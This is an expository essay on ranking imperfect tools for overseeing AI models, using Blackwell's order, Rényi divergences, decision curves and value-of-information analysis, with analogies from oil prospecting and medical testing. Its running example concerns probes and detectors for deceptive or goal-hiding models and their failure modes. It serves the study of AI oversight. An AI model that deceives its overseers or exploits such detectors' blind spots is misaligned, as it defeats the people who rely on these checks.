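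Weber's medical example shows the error. One test detects 70% of cases with 45% false alarms, and the other detects 60% with 20% false alarms. Weber calls them incomparable in Blackwell's sense. But a doctor with the second test could keep 95% of its positive results and change 32.5% of its negative results to positive, choosing them at random. The detection rate would then be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 70% and the false alarm rate 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.325 = 45%, the same as the first test's. The second test therefore ranks above the first for every decision, balanced or not.

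### Overseers without a prior

Some decisions concern a whole population, such as whether to withdraw a chatbot because too many of its responses are deceptive. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies such decisions for a cautious decision-maker who has no prior but sees how often a tool gives each reading across the population. The decision-maker works out which mixtures of states could have produced those rates, then chooses the action whose worst result across those mixtures is best.

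One tool ranks above another in this order if any two mixtures that produce the same overall rates under the first tool also produce the same overall rates under the second. Equivalently, the second tool's likelihood table is the first's multiplied by some matrix. Blackwell's order requires that matrix to be a garbling, but this order allows it to contain negative numbers, because someone who has overall rates can subtract one from another.

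Tools A and B tie. If a share $d$ of responses is deceptive, Tool A raises an alarm on $0.1 + 0.7d$ of all responses and Tool B on $0.4 + 0.55d$. An alarm rate of 17% from Tool A or 45.5% from Tool B implies that exactly 10% of responses are deceptive. A tool that raises an alarm on 51% of deceptive responses and 50% of honest ones would tie with them too.

This result depends on seeing the exact rates. In a sample of 1,000 independent responses, the standard error of the estimated share would be about 1.7 percentage points with Tool A and 2.9 with Tool B. Tool B would need nearly three times as many responses to match Tool A's precision.

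The order does rank some tools when there are three states. For example, a classifier might label each model normal, sycophantic or hiding a goal, and be right only 40% of the time, with its errors split evenly. It would be nearly useless for a decision about a single model, but it ranks above both the sycophancy detector and the goal detector described earlier, because its three label rates determine the share of models of every type, while each detector determines the share of only one.

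### Many independent readings

An overseer can often run a tool more than once. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether two tools that can't be ranked on single readings could be ranked on repeated ones, and later work showed that they can. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, worked out when this happens if there are only two possible states. They define one tool as dominating another in large samples if $n$ independent readings from the first rank above $n$ from the second in Blackwell's order, for every large enough $n$.

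In the earlier pair, for example, one tool always answers and is wrong 10% of the time, while the other is never wrong but sometimes abstains. If the second tool abstains half the time, single readings leave the pair unranked. With several readings, the second tool gives no answer only if it abstains every time, and the probability of that halves with each reading. When both tools give the same number of readings, the second ranks above the first at six readings, not at seven, and always from ten on. It therefore dominates in large samples, even though a single reading from it carries slightly less mutual information at even odds.

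The general condition uses *Rényi divergences*. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of reading $z$ in the true state and $Q(z)$ its probability in the other state. For any positive order $t$ other than 1, the divergence is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{t-1} \log \sum_z P(z)^t\, Q(z)^{1-t}$$

The divergence measures how strongly the readings tend to favour the true state, and higher orders $t$ give more weight to the strongest readings. It approaches the average log-likelihood ratio as $t$ approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as $t$ grows without limit.

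Mu and colleagues prove that one tool dominates another in large samples exactly when its divergence is higher at every order, in both states. The theorem excludes borderline pairs whose strongest readings are equally strong. Each divergence corresponds to the expected payoff in some decision problem, so a dominant tool must have higher divergences. Divergences add across independent readings, so repeating both tools equally often never changes which one has the higher divergence. Proving the converse is harder and uses large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of an unusual total shrinks as readings accumulate.

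Tools A and B fail the condition:

| Order | Deceptive: Tool A | Deceptive: Tool B | Safe: Tool A | Safe: Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 0.82 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Limit | 2.08 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 2.48 |

Tool A is ahead everywhere except at high orders when the model is safe. The exception arises because the absence of an alarm from Tool B is such strong evidence of safety. After $n$ independent readings without an alarm, the odds of safety rise by a factor of $12^n$ with Tool B and $4.5^n$ with Tool A. After $n$ alarms, the odds of deception rise by a factor of $2.375^n$ with Tool B and $8^n$ with Tool A. Neither tool gives stronger evidence in both cases, however large $n$ is. Another theorem in the paper implies that adding the same independent third tool to both doesn't let us rank them either, unless that tool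 can give unlimited evidence.

A weaker order from Moscarini and Smith (2002), which Mu and colleagues describe, does rank Tool A first. It lets the number of readings needed depend on the decision, and considers only decisions with finitely many actions. Each tool has an efficiency index that governs how fast its errors shrink, and lower is better. The index is about 0.707 for Tool A and 0.786 for Tool B. The effect appears quickly at the 10% prior:

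| Miss cost | Independent readings | Value of Tool A | Value of Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 300 | 2 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

For any fixed number of readings, Tool B is still the better choice if a miss does enough harm, so the stricter order leaves the tools unranked.

Comparing different numbers of readings from each tool can produce a full Blackwell ranking. Two readings of Tool A rank above one of Tool B, because holding a model when either reading raises an alarm catches 96% of deceptive models and holds 19% of safe ones. Three readings of Tool B rank above one of Tool A, because holding a model only when all three raise an alarm catches 85.7% of deceptive models and holds 6.4% of safe ones. At the earlier prices of 2 per run for Tool A and 0.5 for Tool B, three runs of Tool B would cost less than one run of Tool A and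 be more valuable in every decision.

All of this assumes that errors are independent once the state is fixed, but repeated readings of one model seldom meet that condition. Many tools give the same output every time on the same transcript, and new prompts produce new transcripts from the same model. A probe that misses a model's style of deception in one transcript will probably miss it in others, and a harmless quirk of the model may keep setting off false alarms.

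Even partial dependence between runs can undo the advantage. Suppose 20% of safe models set off Tool B on every run, and the rest set it off 25% of the time, independently on each run. The false alarm rate for one run is still 40%, but all three runs now raise an alarm on 21% of safe models instead of 6.4%. An overseer who holds a model only after three alarms would then hold more than twice as many safe models as one who uses Tool A.

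An overseer who knows nothing about how the errors are related can't count on any benefit from repetition. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) cites a result by de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin that with two states, two actions and unknown correlation, the cautious strategy is to use only the best single source.

Mu and colleagues left the large-sample question open for more than two states. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) describes an answer that compares tools on a larger family of divergences, each involving several states at once.

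### How much the wrong choice can lose

An overseer who can't rank two tools can still use the Le Cam deficiency to measure how bad the wrong choice could be. The deficiency is the smallest error left when one tool is used to imitate the other. An overseer with Tool A can match Tool B's alarm rates to within 6.8 percentage points by turning 41% of the silences into alarms. With Tool B, an overseer who ignores a third of the alarms gets as close as possible to Tool A's rates, but is still off by 16.7 points.

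Le Cam proved in 1964 that these errors also limit the loss in any decision. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) states this result for losses between 0 and 1, and Wang shows that the largest possible shortfall equals the deficiency. If the best and worst payoffs are 100 apart, choosing Tool A when Tool B would have been better loses at most 6.8, while the opposite mistake can lose up to 16.7. An overseer who must commit to one tool before knowing anything about the decision therefore has a reason to choose Tool A.

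These limits hold for any prior. Tool A's worst case is at a prior of 82%, with both errors equally bad, and Tool B's is at 30%. *On Experiments* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for a fixed prior. With the prior fixed at 10%, the limits fall to 0.8% of the payoff range for Tool A and 5.6% for Tool B.

A small share of the payoff range can be a large share of a tool's value. With a miss cost of 405, Tool A is worth nothing and Tool B's entire value is about 3.4, or 0.8% of the range.

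If the budget allows, the overseer can keep both tools and choose between them once the decision is known. Wang proves a version of Blackwell's theorem for this case. A set of tools is at least as valuable as another tool in every decision exactly when there is a fixed lottery over the set that reveals which tool it has drawn and ranks above the other tool in Blackwell's order.

For example, suppose a third detector flags 87% of deceptive models and 25% of safe ones. Neither Tool A nor Tool B ranks above it, since at a false positive rate of 25% their ROC curves reach 83% and 59%. But tossing a coin to decide which of the two to follow flags 87.5% of deceptive models and the same 25% of safe ones. So an overseer who has both tools never gains by using the third detector instead of the better of the two.

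## How have other fields ranked tests by decision value?

Like overseers, oil prospectors and doctors choose between imperfect tests before making high-stakes decisions. They use the same arithmetic, often with far better data.

### Pricing a seismic test

A classic example comes from Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decision Analysis*. A wildcatter, or independent oil prospector, must decide whether to drill a site before an option on it expires. In Harvard's version, *Unit IV Case Study*, drilling loses $70,000 if the hole is dry, gains $50,000 if it is wet and gains $200,000 if it is soaking. The wildcatter can first buy a seismic test for $10,000, which finds no underground structure (a bad sign), an open structure (a fair one) or a closed structure (a very good one).

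| | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wet | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Soaking | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected payoff from drilling | −$30,500 | $32,900 | $87,500 | $20,000 |

Without the test, the wildcatter should drill, with an expected payoff of $20,000. With it, the wildcatter should drill unless the test finds no structure, which raises the expected payoff to $32,500 before paying for the test. The test is therefore worth $12,500, or $2,500 more than its price. Perfect information would be worth $35,000. All of the test's value comes from the finding of no structure, which occurs 41% of the time and saves an average of $30,500.

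The second half of the case study assumes that the wildcatter has only $100,000 and dislikes risk. The wildcatter would barely accept an even bet between losing all of it and gaining $300,000. This preference and two similar ones give a few points on a utility curve, which shows how much different amounts of money matter to someone. On any risk-averse curve through those points, drilling without the test is worse than walking away. The test's value now comes from good readings, because only they can change the decision.

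Whether the test is still worth $10,000 depends on how the analyst fills in the rest of the curve. Joining the points with straight lines makes buying the test slightly worse than walking away, but a smooth curve can make it slightly better. An overseer with equally rough estimates of the losses shouldn't put much weight on a margin that small.

### Decision curves

Doctors find it hard to quantify the harm of a missed cancer. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced *decision curve analysis*, which requires only a range of plausible decision thresholds. They applied it to a surgeon's decision whether to remove a prostate cancer patient's seminal vesicles, which the cancer may have invaded. As *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains, leaving them in place risks a recurrence, while sparing their tips helps preserve continence.

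The method gives each test a *net benefit*:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times p - (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p) \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $p$ is the prevalence of the disease, used as the prior, and $p_t$ is the decision threshold. Sensitivity is the true positive rate, and 1 − specificity is the false positive rate. The final fraction is the number of true positives that one false positive cancels out. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, because a doctor with that threshold considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

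*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this fraction to a currency exchange rate. In its hypothetical example, 10% of men with a suspicious blood test have high-grade prostate cancer. A further test detects 40% of these cancers and flags 10% of the other men. At a 10% threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0, the same as biopsying no one.

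A decision curve plots the net benefit of each option, including treating everyone and treating no one, against the threshold. The best option is the one with the highest net benefit across the plausible thresholds. Vickers and colleagues consider thresholds only up to 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk of high-grade cancer before a biopsy. At thresholds below about 7%, biopsying everyone is better than using the further test, so a patient who is very worried about cancer should go straight to a biopsy.

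Researchers can fix the range of thresholds before they see the results, so they can't pick the ones that favour their own test. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for an AI classifier, with a range of 5% to 30%. This range covers doctors who consider a missed cancer about 2.3 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

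The best option can change even between very low thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy of physical examination for detecting pelvic fractures*, a meta-analysis, compares scanning every accident patient with scanning only those whose physical examination suggests a fracture. If 10% of patients have a fracture, scanning everyone is better at thresholds below 1.7%, and relying on the examination is better above that. This cutoff is 0.8% if the prevalence is 5% and 2.6% if it is 15%.

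The analysis assumes that the examination correctly clears 92% of patients without a fracture, and its results imply that the examination detects about 86% of fractures. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 of them with fractures, scanning everyone finds about 14 more fractures but adds 828 unnecessary scans. Scanning everyone is better only if the doctor would accept almost 60 unnecessary scans to find one more fracture.

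### Tools A and B on a decision curve

For the overseer, holding a model corresponds to treating a patient. The threshold in the running example is 10/110, so the exchange rate is 10/100, or 0.1.

| Policy | Net benefit | Gain over always holding | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Tool A | 0.08 − 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.071 | 0.061 | 6.1 |
| Follow Tool B | 0.095 − 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.059 | 0.049 | 4.9 |
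| Always hold | 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

The gains are the values of information divided by 100, because the unit of net benefit is one deceptive model caught, and each catch avoids a loss of 100. Repeating the calculation at other thresholds gives the decision curves:

| Decision threshold | Tool A | Tool B | Always hold | Always deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.078 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0 |
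| 5% | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 9.1% | 0.071 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.058 | 0.005 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.020 | −0.145 | −0.500 | 0 |

The curves for Tools A and B cross at about 5.3%, the threshold for an overseer with a miss cost of 180. Values should be compared only within a row because, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* explains, different thresholds represent people with different exchange rates. The fall from 0.078 to 0.071 therefore doesn't mean that Tool A has become less useful to anyone.

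Net benefit can also include the cost of running a test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. At the earlier price of 2 per run, catching a deceptive model would justify up to 50 runs of Tool A, so its deduction is 1/50, or 0.02. The deduction for Tool B, at 0.5 per run, is 0.005. This leaves a net benefit of 0.051 for Tool A and 0.054 for Tool B, so Tool B is again the better choice after costs.

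A detector with a good AUROC can have a poor net benefit if users take its scores at face value. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten. The AUROC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk is 4% and might refuse a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* describes a similar problem in choosing between two real prostate cancer models, where the one with the higher AUROC (0.67 versus 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Overseers should likewise check a probe's scores against labelled cases before treating them as probabilities.

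Few published decision curves include confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that someone rushing home who has timed two bus routes, averaging 30 and 35 minutes, should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Uncertainty matters if the choice can wait, because more data might then be worth collecting.

### Pricing a study before running it

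The *expected value of sample information* is the most that a planned study is worth to a decision-maker. It uses the same formula as the value of Tool A or B, with the study's result as the signal.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that Tool A detects only 50% of deceptive models outside the laboratory, instead of 80%. At 50%, Tool A would be worth 3.1 instead of 6.1. Its expected value is 0.7 × 6.1 + 0.3 × 3.1 = 5.2, which is still more than Tool B's 4.9, so the overseer chooses Tool A. Learning the true detection rate would let the overseer switch to Tool B if the rate is 50%, which gains 1.8. That information is worth 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 for each model the overseer later assesses.

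A small study would recover only part of this value. If the overseer tries Tool A on ten models known to be deceptive, the best rule is to switch to Tool B when Tool A catches six or fewer. Because the study will sometimes lead to the wrong choice, it is worth about 0.35 per model. A study that costs 20 would be worth running only if the overseer goes on to assess at least 58 models.

Health economists used value-of-information analysis to plan OPTIMA, a British trial of molecular tests for breast cancer. Most women whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes have chemotherapy after surgery, although many probably benefit little. Several tests are meant to identify the women who can safely avoid it, but a full trial could include only one.

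Hall, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Value of information analysis of multi-parameter tests for chemotherapy*, ran the competing tests on samples from 302 patients. They then simulated the long-term health effects and costs of following each test, valuing a year of life in full health at £20,000. On average, every test was 0.17 to 0.20 healthy years per patient better than giving everyone chemotherapy, but the estimates were very uncertain.

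To estimate a trial's value, they repeatedly drew a possible set of true values from these uncertain estimates, simulated the data the trial would then produce, and worked out the best policy given those data. A trial of one test, Prosigna, with 2,500 patients in each arm was worth £231 per future patient, or about £8.4 million in total over ten years. Removing all uncertainty would have been worth 0.10 healthy years per patient, or about £2,000.

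A cheap test called IHC4 was the best one to adopt, with the highest expected net benefit after costs, but Prosigna was the most valuable to study. Hall and colleagues point out that studying a test separately would have no value, however good the test was, if it always gave the same results as one that researchers had already evaluated.

The ranking also depended on the main analysis's assumption that the benefit of chemotherapy varies with a patient's test score. When Hall and colleagues instead assumed the same proportional benefit for everyone, giving all patients chemotherapy became better than using any of the tests, and the order of the tests by research value changed markedly. *The use of early decision modelling and value of information analysis*, a report on the same project, says that the results influenced the trial's design even though the analysts had trouble explaining the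 concepts to the team running it.

The main trial used Prosigna, and its results came out in 2026. According to UBC News' *Genomic test co-invented by UBC researchers can help millions* (2026), 68% of the 4,429 patients had low scores. Among them, 95% of those who had chemotherapy and hormone therapy were alive without a recurrence after five years, compared with 94% of those who had hormone therapy alone. The result was very useful, but it doesn't confirm the estimate of £231 per patient, which was an average over all the results the trial might have produced.

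### Comparing people's beliefs by Blackwell's order

People who use a test may fail to take in its information, or take it in but misjudge how sure to be. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the November 2026 experiment with 300 novices, used Blackwell's order to separate these two errors. The novices first judged the probability that each of 100 white blood cells was cancerous, and saw the right answer each time. They then judged 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged new cells without any help.

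The AI was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for that level of accuracy. Another group saw corrected, more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average squared gap between their stated probabilities and the true frequencies fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

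These participants might have learned which cells were hard to judge, or they might have become more cautious about all of them. To find out, the researchers replaced each stated probability with an estimate of how often cells given that probability were cancerous. If someone says 80% about cells that are cancerous 60% of the time, the 80% becomes 60%. This correction removes the effect of any general increase in caution. If a person's corrected probabilities become more spread out in Blackwell's sense, that person has become better at telling the cells apart.

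The small increase in spread mentioned earlier was about the same in all three groups, including the one that saw no probabilities. People therefore seem to have learned from the cautious display to be less certain in general. This exploratory analysis was not preregistered.

General caution can still be valuable to an overseer who takes people's probabilities at face value. In the running example, suppose an auditor estimates a 5% chance of deception for models that are deceptive 15% of the time. An overseer who trusts that estimate would deploy the models, with an expected loss of 15, even though holding them would reduce the expected loss to 8.5. Blackwell's order doesn't account for this kind of error because it assumes that the overseer knows how often each signal occurs in each state.

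The same paper compares two perfectly calibrated systems with equal resolution (the variance of their probabilities). One assigns a probability of 50% in two thirds of cases and 0% or 100% in the rest. The other assigns either 21% or 79%, equally often. The payoff is $1-t$ for treating a sick patient and $-t$ for treating a healthy one, where $t$ is the probability threshold for treatment. The first system has the higher expected payoff at a threshold of 25% (0.292 against 0.269), but the second does better at 50% (0.144 against 0.083).

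### Adding up values across an organisation

A company with several deployment teams may want to know which would gain most from a new tool. The two usual measures are the *buying price*, which is the most a team would pay for the tool's output, and the *expected-utility gain*, which is how much that output raises the team's expected utility. Abbas and Hazen prove in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* that the two measures always rank sources of information the same way across an organisation's decisions only if utility is linear, meaning that each extra dollar matters as much as the last.

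In their example, two departments share the same aversion to risk. Department 1 can take nothing or accept an even bet to win or lose $1,000. Department 2 can take $1,000 for certain or accept a bet with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Each department can learn the outcome of its own bet in advance. With an exponential utility function and a risk tolerance of $3,000, the measures disagree about which department gains more:

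| | Expected-utility gain | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 0.142 | $459 |
| Department 2 | 0.123 | $623 |

Department 2 expects to do well even without the information, so a gain of $623 adds less to its utility than a gain of $459 adds to Department 1's.

Abbas and Hazen advise departments to report buying prices. Headquarters and a department will calculate the same buying price if utility is linear or exponential and the department's payoffs are independent of the rest of the organisation's. AI companies may not meet the second condition, because a hidden flaw in one model could harm every team that deploys it. The running example uses linear utility to value Tools A and B, so the two measures agree, but they might not agree for a company that a single disaster could bankrupt.

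### From patients to AI models

Decision curves should work well for monitoring a chatbot's responses. The overseer makes the same decision many times a day, and reviewers can check a random sample of responses to estimate the base rate of falsehoods they can verify and the false alarm rate.

Deciding whether to release a model is more like the wildcatter's problem than like evaluating a medical test. The wildcatter relied on technical advisers and on records of drilling at sites that were only partly similar. Medical researchers can usually find out who had the disease, through a biopsy or years of follow-up, but overseers rarely have confirmed labels for real AI models.

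Base rates are also much less certain for overseers, who might not know whether 1% or 10% of models are deceptive. In the study of pelvic fractures, a smaller relative change in prevalence, from 5% to 15%, roughly tripled the threshold at which the better policy changed.

Finally, a health service can spread the cost of a study over many patients. The OPTIMA trial was worth £231 per patient, which added up to millions because about 36,000 patients stood to benefit over ten years. The ten-model study of Tool A is worth 0.35 per model, so a company that releases ten models a year would gain only 3.5 a year from it. OPTIMA followed its patients for five years, but AI companies replace their models within months, and a tool's error rates may change with each new model, so the study's results might not apply for even a year. A large validation study is therefore easiest to justify when a wrong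 release would be extremely harmful or when the tool's error rates stay stable across models.

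## Can an explanation add information to what the model already shows?

An overseer considering a tool usually already has the model's inputs and replies, so the tool's value depends on how much it adds to them. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner. The proof is valid, but one of its premises fails in many audits, and no real overseer is an ideal reasoner.

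### The argument premise by premise

Take a classifier that judges whether hotel reviews are fake, and a heatmap that highlights the ten words with the most influence on its verdict. The state is whether the review is fake. The argument has three premises:

1. The explanation is a function of the model's input and output. Here, the review and the verdict determine which words the heatmap highlights.
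2. The user already has the input and the output.
3. The user is an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each combination of input, output and state occurs, updates by Bayes' rule, and can do any calculation at no cost.

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output, $z$ the explanation and $s$ the state. The premises imply that

$$P(x,y,z\mid s) = P(z\mid x,y)\;P(x,y\mid s)$$

The factor $P(z\mid x,y)$ doesn't contain $s$, so the user can produce the explanation from the input and output without knowing the state. The input, output and explanation together are therefore a garbling of the input and output alone. The reverse is also true, because anyone who has all three can discard the explanation. Each signal is a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem they are equally valuable in every decision problem.

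For the same reason, the classifier's verdict adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the information the classifier was given. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation assumes those people are not ideal reasoners.

### Three values of an explanation

If explanations help only imperfect users, researchers need to know how much room those users have to improve. Guo and colleagues define three values for this purpose:

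| Value | Expected payoff of | Minus expected payoff of |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal reasoner with the full input | An ideal reasoner with only the prior |
| Human-complementary | An ideal reasoner with the full input | An ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation |
| Behavioural | People with the explanation | People without it |

The theoretic value depends only on the decision and the input, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is small, the task is a poor test of any explanation. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate an *independent* value, which is what an ideal reasoner would gain from the explanation alone. Tool A's 6.1 is an independent value, because it compares an overseer who sees only Tool A's output with one who sees nothing.

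For the human-complementary value, people's unaided decisions count as a signal. An ideal reasoner who sees these decisions can correct any consistent errors, for example by reversing the decisions of someone who is usually wrong. The remaining value comes from information people didn't use.

Suppose a reviewer who reads transcripts flags 80% of deceptive models and 10% of safe ones, the same rates as Tool A. If the reviewer and Tool A always agree, Tool A adds nothing to the reviewer's verdicts. If their errors are independent, the overseer should hold any model that either of them flags. This lowers the expected loss from 2.9 to 2.11, so Tool A adds 0.79. Used alone, Tool A is worth 6.1 in both cases.

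Researchers measure the behavioural value by giving the explanation to a random half of participants. This value can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than an ideal reasoner who knows only the prior. Guo and colleagues regard that second result as a sign of poor task design, since telling people the prior would have helped them.

### When the state is a fact about the model

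The hotel example keeps the classifier fixed and varies the reviews, but in an audit the overseer wants to know something about the model itself, such as whether it is deceptive. A reading of the model's activations depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) as well as on the input and output, so two models can give the same reply to the same prompt and still have different activations. The probability of a given reading is then $P(z\mid x,y,s)$, which depends on the state $s$, so the proof no longer works.

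The two models that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied are an example, because a probe could usually tell one model's lies from the other's identical but honest denials. In the running example, suppose deceptive and safe models write the same things equally often. Reading the text is then worth 0, and Tool A is worth its full 6.1 even to an overseer who has read everything. Tool A would have to use the model's internals, because a tool that used only the text would raise alarms equally often for both kinds of model.

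An explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner exactly when the probability of getting that explanation, given the input and output, doesn't depend on the state. Methods that use random sampling can meet this condition, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the state.

Guo and colleagues apply their premise to internal features too, which they describe as determined by the input and output. That is true for one fixed model, but not when the overseer is trying to work out which of several possible models is running. Hullman similarly writes that an explanation can at best help people extract information that the model's inputs and outputs already contain. But an explanation can give more than that to an overseer who sees only text.

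Giving the overseer the weights restores the argument, since someone who has the weights and the input could in principle calculate every activation. Whether a tool can add information therefore depends on what the overseer has:

| | Tool that uses only the text | Tool that uses activations |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer has only the text | Can help only a limited reasoner | Can help even an ideal reasoner |
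| Overseer has the text and the weights | Can help only a limited reasoner | Can help only a limited reasoner |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts to the model is in the top row, and the company that trained the model is in the bottom row. The bottom right entry assumes that the overseer already knows which activation patterns accompany deception. Researchers usually learn this from labelled examples, so a probe trained on someone else's examples can give new evidence even to a company that has the weights.

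### Overseers who cannot compute what they have

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about probes that detect properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about the word than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. The paper suggests that this kind of probing may therefore be poorly grounded, and calls for a formal definition of how easily someone can extract information.

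This argument concerns properties of a sentence, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who sees only the model's text and asks whether the model is deceptive. It does apply to a company that has the weights, and such a company also needs a measure of how easy information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose such a measure. Let $V$ be the set of prediction methods that a user is able to carry out. The usable information in a signal $X$ about the state $S$ is

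$$I_V(X \to S) = \min_{f\in V} E[-\log f(S)] \;-\; \min_{f\in V} E[-\log f(S\mid X)]$$

Here $f(S)$ is the probability that the user's method assigns to the true state. The formula takes the lowest average log loss the user can achieve without the signal and subtracts the lowest they can achieve with it. If $V$ contains every possible method, the result is mutual information.

Suppose two activations are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model is deceptive exactly when they have the same sign. An ideal reasoner who sees both numbers knows whether the model is deceptive. A user who can only fit a standard linear probe to them learns nothing, because no weighted sum of the two helps the probe predict deception. If a tool gives this user the product of the two numbers, the probe can predict deception perfectly, so the user gains one bit of information even though the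 ideal reasoner gains none.

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as their main example. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so the Blackwell order ranks the two as equal. But only the plain text is useful to a reader with limited computation. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) likewise separates whether a stored summary preserves the value of the original evidence from whether anyone can use it efficiently.

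A garbling can be more valuable than its source to a limited user. The proof that a garbling is never more valuable assumes that the user can carry out the garbling, but a user who can't decrypt a message can't imitate one who has the plain text. Good's theorem is less affected by the user's limits. Xu and colleagues require that the user can always ignore the signal, which is enough to ensure that usable information is never negative.

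The best tool may also depend on who uses it. An engineer who can train a new classifier on raw activations may learn more from them than from a plain-language summary, while a manager may learn nothing from the activations.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a related idea to explain how AlphaZero, a game-playing system, could learn so much from simple rules and no human games. The rules determine what good play is, but it takes a great deal of computation to make that information usable. Their measure, *epiplexity*, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. As they point out, it doesn't measure whether that structure is relevant to a particular task, so an overseer couldn't use it to choose a tool for one decision.

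Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give an example that assigns a dollar value to this kind of help. A safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to someone who learns it. The combination has 40 binary digits, and there is time to try only $2^{20}$ combinations (about a million). Without any of the digits, the chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about $1. Knowing the first 20 digits makes success certain, so they are worth almost the full $1,000,000. The usual calculation appears to give them a value of 0, because they reveal nothing about the secret number.

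Halpern and Pass include such cases by treating the results of calculations as part of the unknown state. Someone may be unsure whether a large number is prime, even though the answer is a mathematical fact. Similarly, an overseer who has a model's weights can still put the probability of deception at 10%. Tool A is then worth 6.1 if the overseer has no practical way to work out the answer from the weights. If a complete analysis of the weights were possible at a cost of 4, it would play the same role as the infallible manual audit, and Tool A would be worth only 1.32.

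Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of limited user. Misinformed users see only a noisy version of the input, and an explanation can help by making the relevant pattern easier to find. Misoptimising users have accurate beliefs but choose their actions unreliably, and an explanation can help them judge when the model's prediction is right and they should follow it. Uninformed users know nothing about how the inputs, predictions or explanations relate to the truth, and an explanation can't help them unless it directly gives the probability of each state.

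### An audit with sparse autoencoders

In the toxic-comment audit mentioned earlier, Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. For each test input, they picked one of the two at random to continue the text. The auditor saw the input, the continuation and descriptions of one to five SAE features, and had to say whether the model that wrote the continuation was trained on toxic or harmless comments. No people took part, since Qwen3-14B, a larger language model, both wrote the feature descriptions and served as the auditor.

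| Features shown | Gain in the simulated auditor's accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The value of the features to an ideal reasoner levelled off at three features, within about 4% of the ceiling. The fourth and fifth therefore gave an ideal reasoner almost no new information, but they doubled the simulated auditor's gain from 0.02 to 0.04, probably because they repeated evidence that the auditor had overlooked in the first three. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor got too little out of the features and that training might help. Automated auditors in larger experiments have also failed to use good evidence.

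This experiment violates the premise that the input and output determine the explanation. Because the researchers chose the model at random, the input text contains no evidence about which model ran. If the SAE features depended only on the input, they would contain none either, so their value presumably comes from differences between the two models.

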